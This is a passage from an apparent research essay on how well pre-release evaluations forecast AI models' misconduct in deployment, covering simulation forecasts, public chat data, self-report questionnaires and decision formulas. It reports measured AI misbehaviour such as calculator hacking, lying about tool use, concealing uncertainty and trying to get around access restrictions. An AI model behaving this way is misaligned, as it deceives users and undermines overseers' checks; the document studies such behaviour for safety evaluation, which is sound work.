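Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because a single session may involve hundreds of actions on files and networks that have since changed. The team therefore had another AI model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, it was wrong only 11.6% of the time. These results show that the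 simulation can look realistic, but only a comparison with later sessions can show whether it predicts accurately. OpenAI has kept using the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts based on internal coding sessions.

### Why a correlation of 0.91 can add so little

Across 60 pairs (20 behaviors in each of three releases), the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, far higher than is typical in personnel testing. But when Williams and colleagues tested their GPT-5.4 forecasts against the simple assumption that every behavior would stay as common as it had been in GPT-5.2, they found no overall gain (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to simulation about two times in three.

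Both results are correct. Some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 invented facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and promoted or assisted extremism in fewer than 5. Someone who knew nothing about GPT-5.4 could make forecasts with a high correlation just by knowing that models make things up much more often than they promote extremism. Rates differ enormously between behaviors, but about half of the behaviors changed by a factor of less than about 1.5 from one model to the next.

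Across the 20 behaviors with published rates for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a log-scale correlation of 0.88 with those rates. Using the old GPT-5.2 rates as forecasts gives a correlation of 0.87.

A developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 already has the rates for GPT-5.2, so it needs an evaluation to improve on the predictions it could make without the test. This improvement is called incremental validity. Researchers usually measure it by predicting the outcome from the old information alone, then checking how much more of the variation they can explain by adding the new information. The GPT-5.2 rates account for 76% of the variation in the logarithms of the GPT-5.4 rates, and adding the simulation raises this to 80%. With only 20 behaviors, an increase of that size could be due to chance.

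Another way is to correlate the predicted change with the actual change, which removes the differences between behaviors. This correlation is about 0.39, but leaving out calculator hacking alone would raise it to about 0.73.

The simulation is still useful when behavior changes substantially. It came closer than the simple rule of assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. When little has changed, the simple rule is usually close, and a simulation mostly adds its own errors. The rule fails when a new model behaves differently, and developers should worry most about those releases. However, a developer learns which kind of release it had only after deployment.

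The result also depends on the scoring rule, which measures how improbable the actual counts would have been if the forecast were right. In practice, common behaviors dominate the total. The forecast's large loss on fabricated facts almost exactly canceled its large gain on lying about tools, so calculator hacking decided the comparison. The team also discovered that it had registered the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error made the simple rule look better and moved the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. A developer who cares far more about extremism than about fabricated facts should choose different weights before seeing the results.

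The 0.91 also can't replace the 0.3 in the running example, because it is calculated across different behaviors rather than across different models on the same conduct. The 1,000 imaginary models in the example looked alike on everything the developer knew before the test, so their 0.3 is already incremental validity. If a developer found a correlation of 0.3 without adjusting for the record of earlier models, and then combined it with a base rate from that record, it would count the same evidence twice.

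### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. WildChat is a public substitute, a set of a million conversations that users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. When Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 of these conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would behave worse on a given behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

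Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real ones. They also ranked the models on each behavior, first by WildChat rate and then by real rate, which is closer to what a release decision needs. The average rank correlation was 0.57 over 18 behaviors. Differences between behaviors can't inflate this figure, so it is better evidence of useful validity than the 0.65, even though it is lower and each ranking contains only a handful of models.

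Predictions were least accurate for agents, with errors about 37 times as large for six behaviors connected with tools and longer tasks as for the rest. Conversations from 2023 contain little of this kind of work, which includes the break-in in the running example. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviors only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealing uncertainty, which is hard to spot without knowing what the model had worked out.

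Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies and compared the result with a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits in invented scenarios. For the 11 models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.97. This agreement doesn't confirm that either method predicts conduct in deployment, because neither ranking involved real use and both methods could miss the same failures. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may reflect a model's general quality more than its tendency toward rare, high-stakes failures.

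### Asking the model, and ranking it

Asking a model how it will behave would be much easier. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tested this approach with 11 models and four tasks: a gambling card game, resisting pressure to agree, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. When the questionnaire asked about the specific behavior and the task followed in the same conversation, answers and behavior had an average correlation of 0.40, excluding implicit bias. The correlation for implicit bias was negative, with models giving more stereotyped responses in the settings where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias.

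Giving a model the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation can overstate how well its answers predict its behavior. For agreeing under pressure, the correlation was 0.47 in the same conversation but fell to −0.07 in separate conversations. The models' answers stayed fairly stable while their behavior changed completely, so the questionnaire had apparently been influencing the behavior it was supposed to predict. The correlation for honesty fell less, from 0.67 to 0.53. Overall, only 2 of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. Separate conversations are the fairer test because users don't start by giving the model a questionnaire.

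These correlations measure whether each model's answers and behavior moved together when the researchers varied its settings and instructions. A developer comparing whole models would instead need to know whether the model with the more reassuring answers also behaves better.

A related problem is that a benchmark ranking on one set of tasks may not hold on another. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a competition to build AI agents for industrial maintenance. Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios, and the organizers then ran the teams' best entries on 11 hidden scenarios involving unfamiliar equipment. In the planning part, public and hidden scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams, although hidden scores were 11 points lower on average. In the part about carrying out plans,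 the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams. The public leader in that part fell from 73% to 45%, while two teams rose from 45% to 64%.

This falls short of proving that the public scores were worthless, because each of the 11 scenarios is worth 9 points and the 13 teams had only five different public scores among them. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) calculate that the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. They propose ranking agents by how well their positions hold up on new tasks, which they call predictive validity. This is a sensible improvement on ranking by average score, but they acknowledge that they have no data connecting any of these rankings with outcomes in real use, such as how often a human operator had to overrule the agent.

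### Too few models

A developer that wants to validate a test across models has very few of them. The standard way to find the uncertainty in a correlation is to convert r to a quantity whose errors are close to a bell curve:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of Fisher's z is 1 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of models. Suppose a developer finds r = 0.5 from 10 models. Then z is 0.549, and the 95% margin is 1.96 / √7, or 0.741, so the interval for z runs from −0.192 to 1.290. Converting back to r gives an interval from −0.19 to 0.86, so the test could predict conduct in deployment very well or be slightly negatively correlated with it.

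If the developer in the running example had measured its r of 0.3 on 18 past releases, the confidence interval would be −0.19 to 0.67. With the same 200 flags per 1,000 models, the detection rate could be anywhere from about 10%, which is worse than flagging models at random, to about 75%. The developer would need 44 comparable models before the interval for r = 0.3 excluded zero, and more than 300 to estimate r to within about 0.1, but no developer has released that many.

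Comparing many behaviors, or several versions of each model, provides more data, but the data points aren't independent. Williams and colleagues have 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes from only three releases. If something is wrong with the simulation of one release, as it apparently was for GPT-5.4, many of the 20 forecasts for that release can be wrong together. The effective sample size for predicting the next release is therefore closer to 3 than to 60.

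### Seeing only the released models

A developer can observe conduct in deployment only for the models it released. If it held the others back because of poor scores, the released models have a narrower range of scores, which makes the correlation between scores and conduct smaller. Personnel psychologists call this range restriction. It is common in hiring, because employers never find out how the applicants they rejected would have done the job.

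If the developer selects by score alone, and the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation among released models is:

observed r = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation among all candidates, and u is the standard deviation of scores among released models divided by the standard deviation among all candidates. In the running example, the developer passes 800 of 1,000 models, which makes u about 0.76. The correlation among those 800 would be about 0.23 instead of 0.3. If the developer released only the higher-scoring half, it would be about 0.19. A developer can invert the formula to recover the correlation among all candidates, but its assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly, and a few dozen models are too few to check them.

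The effect is worse if the developer repairs the models that fail. Suppose an evaluation shows that a model tries to get around access restrictions, and the developer retrains it before release. The released model then behaves well despite its bad original score, so the evaluation seems to have been wrong. To avoid this, the developer should record a score for the version it releases, after any retraining. It could also run rejected versions on replayed conversations, with simulated tools, to get some evidence of how they would have behaved.

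### Errors in the grading

When there are hundreds of thousands of conversations to check, an AI model usually judges whether each reply or session contains misconduct. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites a maintenance benchmark in which an AI judge scored 0.61 on a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect. Human experts scored between 0.74 and 0.82 on the same 30 scenarios.

Random grading errors make a correlation look smaller than it is. If the measure of deployment conduct has a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of its variation is real, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √0.6, or 0.77. An observed r of 0.3 would then correspond to about 0.39 with perfect grading. A developer can reasonably correct for noise in the measure of conduct, because it cares about what the model really does. It should not correct for noise in the evaluation, because it has to use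 that noisy evaluation to make the decision.

Grading errors that affect the simulation and real use in the same way are more dangerous, because they can make a forecast look better than it is. If the grader misses a subtle kind of lying in the simulation, it will also miss it in real use, and the two rates will agree even though both are too low. False alarms can also hide a forecast's errors when the behavior is rare. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are harmful and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. It will flag about 100 harmless replies along with the 10 harmful ones. If the next model produced twice as many harmful replies, the measured rate would rise only from about 110 to 120 per 100,000. People could find the false alarms by checking a random sample of flagged replies, but when the behavior is rare, they would need to check a very large sample of unflagged replies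 to find many of the misses.

### Changes in use and in the models

Even a perfectly measured correlation describes only past deployments. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical behavior, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Users bring different requests during the school year or after a news event, and OpenAI adjusts a model's standing instructions after release. Part of an apparent forecasting error may therefore have nothing to do with the model. Using the most recent conversations should help, but randomly splitting the same weeks' traffic between the old and new models would give a cleaner comparison.

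New abilities are a bigger problem, because they change what people ask for. Conversations with a chat-only model are a poor guide to what users will do with a successor that can operate their computers for a day. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after such a change in abilities. The four models they studied were closely related and released within about seven months.

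The relationship between a test and conduct can change with a new model. In the self-report experiments, the same questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.75 with behavior for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same company. A developer who had validated the questionnaires on one model and relied on them for the other would have been wrong about both the direction and the size of the correlation.

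The best protection is to validate the test in the way the developer will use it. The developer should fit the relationship between scores and conduct using only earlier generations, forecast the next generation's conduct, and record how far off the forecast was. It should decide how much to trust the evaluation on the next release from these forecast errors rather than from the tighter fit among models it has already seen. A developer with data from only two or three generations can't estimate those errors well, so it should test its release decision against a wide range of values for r, including zero.

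## Calculating whether a weak test should change the decision

A test has value for a release decision only if at least one of its results would move the probability of serious failure across the risk threshold. Otherwise, the developer will make the same decision it would have made without the test, however well the test predicts.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) applies the same rule to repairs, using the example of an AI agent that conducts video job interviews. It shows that a finding is worth nothing exactly when the best repair is the same under every finding. This happens when a firm has nobody available to fix anything, or when repairs are free and engineers plentiful, so the firm fixes everything.

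An evaluation that can't affect a release may still have other uses. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on testing AI products, argues that every evaluation should have a clear role in decision-making. Some evaluations only help developers find and fix a weakness. Others are guardrails, which can block a launch because of a rare but damaging failure even if average quality has improved. The calculations here are for evaluations meant to affect the release.

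### Two formulas for the value of a test

Let p be the base rate, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. As before, releasing an acceptable model gains b, releasing one that fails seriously loses L, and holding a model gives 0.

Suppose the developer would release the model without a test. A pass then changes nothing, so any value comes from the flags. A share p × s of models would fail and get flagged, and holding each of them avoids a loss of L. A share (1 − p) × f are acceptable but get flagged anyway, and holding each of them gives up b. So:

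value of the test = p × s × L − (1 − p) × f × b

Now suppose the developer would hold the model without a test. A flag then changes nothing, and any value comes from releasing models that pass. Of all models, (1 − p) × (1 − f) are acceptable and pass, gaining b each, while p × (1 − s) would fail but pass anyway, losing L each:

value of the test = (1 − p) × (1 − f) × b − p × (1 − s) × L

A negative figure means following the test would be worse than the default. The developer should then ignore the result, so the test is worth zero, or less than zero after the cost of running it.

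The first formula is positive exactly when the risk after a flag is above the threshold, and the second exactly when the risk after a pass is below it. So a test is worth following only if the threshold lies between the risk after a pass and the risk after a flag.

Both formulas describe the same policy of releasing the models that pass and holding the ones that don't. They differ only in what they compare it with. A developer who would have released the model anyway should not use the second formula, because it counts the whole benefit of releasing as a benefit of the test.

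### From a correlation to a failure rate

The formulas need a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, but researchers often report only a validity coefficient (r). *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (Taylor and Russell, 1939) shows how to derive those rates from the coefficient. At the time, a common way to judge a hiring test was by its "efficiency", 1 − √(1 − r²). By that measure, a test with r = 0.5 is only 13% as good as a perfect one, and one with r = 0.3 is less than 5% as good, so many people had concluded that hiring tests were hardly worth using.

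Taylor and Russell thought this was too pessimistic. They proposed a more practical measure, the share of people hired who turn out to be satisfactory. That share depends on r, on the share of workers who would be satisfactory without the test, and on the selection ratio, which is the share of applicants the employer accepts. If half of all workers are satisfactory and the employer takes the top-scoring 30% on a test with r = 0.5, then 74% of those hired will be satisfactory. If the employer takes only the top 10%, 84% will be. An employer who has to accept nearly everyone gains almost nothing from the test, however valid it is.

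They published eleven tables of these rates, which also work for AI models. For the risk after a flag, "satisfactory" means "will fail seriously" and "selected" means "flagged". With a base rate of 5%, r = 0.3 and a tenth of models flagged, the table gives 0.12, a 12% risk. The risk after a pass comes from the table in which 95% are satisfactory, with "selected" now meaning "passed". If nine-tenths of models pass, that table gives 0.96, so the risk is about 4%.

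The tables round to two decimal places, which is too coarse for a developer with a low threshold. An entry of 0.99 could mean a risk anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. The tables also give only the failure rate, not how bad a failure would be.

### The running example with a tenth of models flagged

The developer in the running example has so far flagged the worst-scoring fifth of models. At a 10% threshold, this gains practically nothing, because the risk after a flag is also about 10%. Flagging only the worst tenth works better.

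If scores and conduct follow a bivariate normal distribution with r = 0.3, the chance that a model is in both the worst tenth of scores and the worst twentieth of conduct is 1.225%. Dividing this by the 5% base rate of serious failure gives a detection rate of 24.5%. Another 8.775% of models are flagged but acceptable, so the false-alarm rate is 8.775 / 95, or 9.2%. Out of 1,000 models, about 12 of the 100 flagged would fail seriously, as would about 38 of the 900 that pass. The risk is therefore 12% after a flag and 4.2% after a pass, which agrees with the published tables.

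With a 10% threshold, L = 9b and the default is to release. The first formula gives:

0.05 × 0.245 × 9b − 0.95 × 0.092 × b = 0.110b − 0.088b ≈ 0.02b

So the flag changes the decision, but it adds only 0.0225b, about a twentieth of the 0.45b that a perfect test would add. If b accrues evenly over 12 months, that gain is about a week's worth, so an evaluation that delayed every release by two weeks would do more harm than good. Flagging the optimal share of models, about 8%, raises the gain only to 0.0232b.

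With a 1% threshold, L = 99b and the default is to hold. The second formula gives:

0.95 × 0.908 × b − 0.05 × 0.755 × 99b = 0.86b − 3.74b ≈ −2.9b

Releasing the models that pass would be far worse than holding all of them, so the developer should ignore the result. A stricter passing threshold doesn't help much. Even if only the best-scoring tenth pass, 1.2% of them would have a serious failure.

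In the bivariate normal model, an even stricter developer could keep each released model's risk below 1% by releasing only those that score in roughly the best 3%. This would gain about 0.007b on average, and it would rely on the tail of the assumed normal distribution, which nobody has checked. A test with r = 0.3 therefore makes no practical difference to the decision at a 1% threshold.

If nine in ten models pass, the test would have to be far better for the risk after a pass to be 1%. Of the 50 models that would fail, only 9 could be among the 900 that pass, so the test would have to catch the other 41, a detection rate of 82%. Then 41 of the 100 flagged models would fail, and in Taylor and Russell's table a proportion of 0.41 falls between r = 0.85 and r = 0.90. Taylor and Russell gave the usual range of r for hiring tests as 0.2 to 0.5.

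The two formulas assume that the developer can only release or hold a model. Suppose the developer with the 10% threshold can also retrain models, and that this makes four-fifths of those that would fail acceptable. Each model fixed this way is worth 10b, because a gain of b replaces a loss of 9b. Retraining is then worth 0.4b for an untested model, 0.98b for a flagged one and 0.34b for one that passed. If retraining costs 0.5b, the developer should retrain only flagged models, and the test is worth about 0.05b, more than twice its value when the developer could only hold them. If retraining costs 0.1b, the test is worth nothing because the developer should retrain every model whatever the result.

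### When a valid test does worse than no test

A valid test can still lead to more wrong decisions than ignoring it would. Meehl and Rosen (1955) made this point about psychological diagnosis in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They said that an efficient test has to produce more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone, and complained that nobody could check this for most published tests because base rates were "virtually never reported".

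*Prediction*, a chapter of an online textbook on psychological assessment, gives an example adapted from their paper. An army tests 2,000 recruits, of whom 100 (5%) will adjust poorly to basic training. The test flags 86 of those 100, along with 422 of the 1,900 who will adjust well, so it classifies about 78% of recruits correctly. Accepting everyone without the test would be correct for 95% of them.

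Whether a real test beats guessing from the base rate can also depend on how common cases are. *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016) gives figures for one scale of the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire. In a group where 16% of people were cases, one cutoff caught every case and classified 74% of people correctly, but calling everyone a non-case would have been right 84% of the time. In a group where 45% were cases, the same cutoff was right 82% of the time, compared with 55% for calling everyone a non-case.

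Even so, *Prediction* points out that using a screening test that lowers overall accuracy can be sensible when a missed case is much worse than a false alarm. In the army example, 17% of flagged recruits would adjust poorly, compared with 0.9% of those who passed (14 of 1,492). By the check given earlier, the test is worth following at any threshold between 0.9% and 17%.

If the recruits were AI models and L were 9b, following this test would be worth 0.18b, about eight times as much as following the one in the running example. At a 1% threshold, the test would still barely justify releasing models, with a gain of 0.05b. So a developer who dismissed the test because 78% is worse than 95% would make a serious mistake.

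The correlation between a flag and a failure in the army example is only 0.32, but both are yes-or-no outcomes. If the same bell-curve model of graded scores and graded conduct produced those outcomes, the scores and conduct would need a correlation of about 0.7, far above the 0.3 in the running example.

### How strong a result has to be

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how strong a result must be to change a decision. For a threshold t and a base rate p:

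required likelihood ratio = [t / (1 − t)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

If the developer would release by default, a flag must have a likelihood ratio above this figure. If it would hold by default, a pass must have one below it. Each cell in the table gives the result that could change the decision and how strong it has to be:

| Base rate | Threshold 0.1% | Threshold 1% | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 25% |
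|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | pass < 0.099 | any | flag > 5.2 | flag > 11 | flag > 33 |
| 2.5% | pass < 0.039 | pass < 0.39 | flag > 2.1 | flag > 4.3 | flag > 13 |
| 5% | pass < 0.019 | pass < 0.19 | any | flag > 2.1 | flag > 6.3 |
| 10% | pass < 0.009 | pass < 0.091 | pass < 0.47 | any | flag > 3.0 |
| 15% | pass < 0.006 | pass < 0.057 | pass < 0.30 | pass < 0.63 | flag > 1.9 |

"Any" means that the base rate equals the threshold. Without a test, the developer is then indifferent, so even slight evidence can determine the decision.

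In the running example with a tenth of models flagged, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 2.65 and a pass has a ratio of 0.83. The flag is strong enough to change the decision in three of the ten cells that require a flag, but the pass isn't strong enough in any of the twelve that require a pass.

A developer can use the table before paying for an evaluation. With a base rate of 5% and a threshold of 0.1%, for example, an unacceptable model must be more than 50 times less likely to pass than an acceptable one. If nobody on the team believes the evaluation is that good, its result shouldn't appear in the argument for release.

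With a 10% threshold and fixed detection and false-alarm rates, the test in the running example can change the decision only when the base rate is between about 4% and 12%. The developer's range is wider, from 2.5% to 15%.

### Why stopping a release takes less than permitting one

A weak test can justify stopping a release more easily than it can justify permitting one. The reason is in the two likelihood ratios:

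likelihood ratio of a flag = s / f

likelihood ratio of a pass = (1 − s) / (1 − f)

A flag can be strong evidence even if the test misses nearly every failure, as long as the test flags acceptable models much less often than failing ones. Suppose a test catches only 5% of the models that would fail, but flags just one acceptable model in 200. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises a model's risk of failure from 5% before testing to 34%. The correlation between flags and failures is only 0.12, yet a developer whose threshold for stopping a release is a 10% or even a 25% risk would stop the release of a flagged model.

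A pass on the same test lowers the risk only from 5% to 4.8%. Reducing false alarms can't fix this, because the likelihood ratio of a pass is always at least 1 − s, where s is the share of models that would fail that the test catches. A test must catch at least 80% of these models to cut the odds of failure by a factor of five, and at least 99% to cut them by a factor of 100.

A test needs much higher validity for a pass to halve the risk than for a flag to double it. With a base rate of 5% and a test that flags a tenth of models, a flag doubles the risk to 10% when r is about 0.22. For a pass to halve the risk to 2.5%, r has to be between 0.65 and 0.70.

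This asymmetry comes from how common each result is, and not from any special power of bad news. The average of the risk after a flag and the risk after a pass, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the base rate. So the rarer result moves the probability further. If the developer reserved a "pass" for the best-scoring tenth of models, an r of only 0.17 would be enough to halve their risk. The validity needed for a pass to leave a 1% risk depends just as heavily on how many models pass:

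| Share of models that pass | r needed for a 1% risk after a pass |
|---|---|
| Best 10% | 0.33 |
| Best 50% | 0.54 |
| Best 90% | 0.85 to 0.90 |

A developer with a low threshold might therefore set a very demanding standard instead of looking for a better test. This is sound in principle for a developer who would otherwise hold every model, but many evaluations can't tell an excellent model from a good one. Zhang and Esposito studied an interview agent whose recordings were scored by reviewers on nine groups of faults, and the typical group got full marks in more than 90% of recordings. If half of all models get a perfect score on a safety test, a developer can't use it to pick out the best tenth.

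A developer also needs to know less about a test to act on a flag than to act on a pass. In the example with one false alarm in 200, a flag raises the risk above 10% if the test catches just over 1% of the models that would fail. To act on a pass at a 1% threshold, the developer has to show that the test catches more than 80% of such models, which is hard when few or none of its past models have failed.

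A developer need not stop a release after every flag. In the running example, 12% of flagged models are unacceptable, which is below the 15% threshold, so the developer should release them anyway.

### When the costs are uncertain

Most developers won't be able to say whether a serious failure is exactly 9 times as bad as a good release is good. Decision curve analysis, which medical researchers introduced in 2006, deals with this by calculating the value of a test at every reasonable threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define the quantity on the curve as follows:

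net benefit = s × p − f × (1 − p) × w

Here w is the odds at the threshold, t / (1 − t), which equals b / L. Net benefit is therefore the first value formula divided by L. Its unit is failures caught per model, so a net benefit of 0.0025 is equivalent to catching 2.5 failures in every 1,000 models with no false alarms.

The method compares the test with two policies that need no test, which are to treat every patient and to treat none. For a developer, these correspond to holding every model and releasing every model. In the running example, the net benefit per 1,000 models is:

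| Risk threshold | L / b | Hold every model | Release every model | Follow the test | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 40 | 0 | 11 | Hold all |
| 3% | 32 | 21 | 0 | 9.5 | Hold all |
| 5% | 19 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 | Follow the test |
| 7% | 13 | −22 | 0 | 5.6 | Follow the test |
| 10% | 9 | −56 | 0 | 2.5 | Follow the test |
| 15% | 5.7 | −118 | 0 | −3.2 | Release all |

Following the test is the best policy for thresholds from 4.2% to about 12%, which means a serious failure is about 7 to 23 times as bad as a good release is good. A developer who puts L between 8b and 20b can therefore use the test without choosing an exact value. If the range is 5b to 100b, the best policy depends on where L falls within it, and the developer would do better to narrow the range than to refine the test.

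The range of thresholds has to be defensible, because almost any test looks good at some threshold. Vickers and colleagues describe an invented study in which a statistical model helps doctors decide which men need a prostate biopsy. The model beats the other policies except at thresholds below 2 or 3%, which Vickers and colleagues consider hard to defend for a painful procedure that can cause sepsis. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 5% to 95% but interprets only 5% to 30%, a range fixed in advance. At 5%, a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and at 30%, about 2.3 times as bad. A developer should also choose its range before seeing the curve.

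The net benefit should also account for the burden of running the test. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would be willing to give a perfect test to find one true case, then subtracting 1 divided by that number from the net benefit. If a developer would evaluate at most 500 models to find one that would fail, it should subtract 2 per 1,000. At the 10% threshold, this reduces the 2.5 per 1,000 to 0.5.

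More controversially, Vickers and colleagues say that statistical significance should generally not be used to choose between policies. Someone in a hurry should take the bus route with the shorter average time, even if the difference between the routes isn't significant. By this reasoning, a developer who measured r = 0.3 on 18 past releases can't dismiss a flag just because the true correlation might be zero, though the uncertainty is a reason to improve the estimate. If r were equally likely to be 0, 0.3 or 0.6, the average risk after a flag would be about 14%, slightly higher than if r were known to be 0.3. This is because the risk after a flag increases more when r goes from 0.3 to 0.6 than it decreases when r goes from 0.3 to 0.

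A decision curve can also show when a test ranks models correctly but misstates their risk. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every predicted risk by ten. The ranking of patients stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would be told his risk is 4% and refuse a biopsy. A developer could similarly underestimate risk by using the relationship between scores and failures in older models to predict failures in a more dangerous generation.

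### Checking the bell curves

All the figures for r = 0.3 assume that scores and conduct follow bell curves, with a straight-line relationship and even scatter around the line. Serious failures are the part of the distribution where this assumption is least certain. An evaluation might track everyday misconduct well and have nothing to do with whatever causes a break-in. Or acceptable models might all behave much alike, while models that would fail form a separate group with noticeably worse scores. Each of these is compatible with a correlation of 0.3, but the risks come out very differently:

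| How scores relate to conduct | Risk after a flag | Risk after a pass | Gain from following the test at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores track everyday conduct but not serious failures | 5% | 5% | −0.05b |
| Bell curves throughout | 12% | 4.2% | 0.02b |
| Two groups, and scores differ only between them | 26% | 2.7% | 0.16b |

In all three rows, the assumed base rate is 5% and the test flags a tenth of models. In the last row, both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and their averages are about 1.4 standard deviations apart.

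One way to find out which row applies is to draw an expectancy chart (Allred's term), which shows the share of successes or failures in each band of test scores. With bell curves and r = 0.3, about 12% of the worst-scoring tenth of models should fail, 8% of the next tenth, and 1.2% of the best tenth. A flat chart would suggest that the first row applies, and a much steeper one would suggest the last.

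The chart needs far more models than any developer has. With 200 models, the worst tenth contains 20, of which we would expect about 2.5 to fail with bell curves and 5 with two separate groups. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. A developer with 18 releases would have only two models in the worst tenth. Using many versions of each model, a developer can draw a useful chart for milder and more common misconduct, but that chart can't rule out the possibility in the first row, that mild misconduct and serious failures have different causes.

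A practical alternative is to check whether the decision is the same under all three assumptions. At a 1% threshold, the developer should hold the model in every row, because the risk is above 1% even after a pass. At a 10% threshold, the decision depends on the assumption, since a flag should stop the release in two rows but not in the third. A developer who considers the three assumptions equally likely should still act on the flag, because the average risk after a flag is then about 14% and following the test gains about 0.04b on average.

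## Using a weak test to choose among candidate models

A developer often has several candidates for release, such as checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) or versions of one model with different safeguard settings. A company buying access to a model can choose among vendors. A test too weak to show that any candidate is acceptable can still help pick the best one.

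A weak test is more useful for choosing among candidate models than for judging one model against a fixed threshold. If the candidates all look alike beforehand, any evidence that one is better is a reason to prefer it, and a test with r = 0.3 achieves 30% of what a perfect test would. When the developer in the running example judged single models against a threshold of 10%, flagging the worst tenth, the test achieved only about 5%.

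### The Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser formula

The 30% comes from the standard formula of selection utility analysis. Cabrera and Raju, in *Utility Analysis*, trace it to Brogden, who published it in 1949, and to Cronbach and Gleser, who added the cost of testing in 1965. For a single choice, it is:

expected gain = r × spread of outcomes × average standardized score of those selected − cost of testing

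The gain is the improvement over choosing at random. The spread is the standard deviation of the outcome's value across candidates, and a standardized score is the number of standard deviations above the candidates' average. An employer who hires several people gets the gain once for each person hired but has to pay to test every applicant.

The gain before costs is proportional to r because the formula assumes a linear relationship, in which each additional standard deviation in score predicts r additional standard deviations in outcome. The square of r, which is only 9% here, badly understates how useful the test is for choosing among models.

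A weak test can be worth more than a strong one if more depends on the choice. In Cabrera and Raju's illustration, an employer accepts 40% of applicants. A test with r = 0.25 gains 7,243 per hire for a job where the standard deviation of performance is worth 30,000, while a test with r = 0.65 gains 3,139 for a job where it is worth 5,000. A single choice of model can affect millions of users, so even small differences in conduct between candidate models can add up to large differences in their total effect.

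If the developer already has a way of ranking the candidates, r has to be the improvement in validity over that method. Suppose the existing method has a validity of 0.1 and the developer adds an unrelated test with a validity of 0.3. The best combination of the two has a validity of about 0.32, so r is about 0.22.

### The best of five and the best of ten

For a choice among a few candidates, the average score of those selected is the average highest score in a group of that size. If scores follow a bell curve, the results at r = 0.3 are:

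| Candidates | Winner's average score | Expected gain in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |

Both columns are in standard deviations. With one candidate there is no choice to make, so the gain is zero and the effort of running the test is wasted. The gain grows more slowly as candidates are added. Going from one candidate to ten adds 0.46, but adding another 90 adds only 0.29.

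Personnel psychologists can look up similar figures in the Naylor-Shine tables. O'Reilly's *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score* gives the average outcome, in standard deviations, for everyone above a cutoff on the test. Unlike the Taylor-Russell tables, these don't require the user to divide outcomes into successes and failures. They assume a large pool, so they slightly overstate the gain from a small one. The top tenth of a large pool averages 1.76 standard deviations above the mean on the test, for a gain of 0.53 at r = 0.3, compared with 0.46 for the best of exactly ten.

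Testing costs can make a larger pool worse than a smaller one. Suppose the candidates' value has a standard deviation of 0.2b, where b is the gain from releasing an acceptable model, and testing each candidate costs 0.005b. Choosing from five gains 0.070b and costs 0.025b, for a net gain of 0.045b. Choosing from ten gains 0.092b and costs 0.050b, for a net gain of 0.042b. Testing six or seven would be best.

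The top-scoring model may also be too slow or too expensive for the developer to run. Similarly, Cabrera and Raju cite evidence that the best applicants don't always accept job offers, which lowers the average score of the people an employer hires. If the developer has to use the runner-up out of five models, the expected gain drops from 0.35 to 0.15 standard deviations.

Checkpoints from one training run may all behave much alike, which limits the gain from choosing among them. If five checkpoints share 90% of the variance in conduct, and the test still correlates with the rest at r = 0.3, the gain is only 0.11 standard deviations. Five models with different training would be a better pool.

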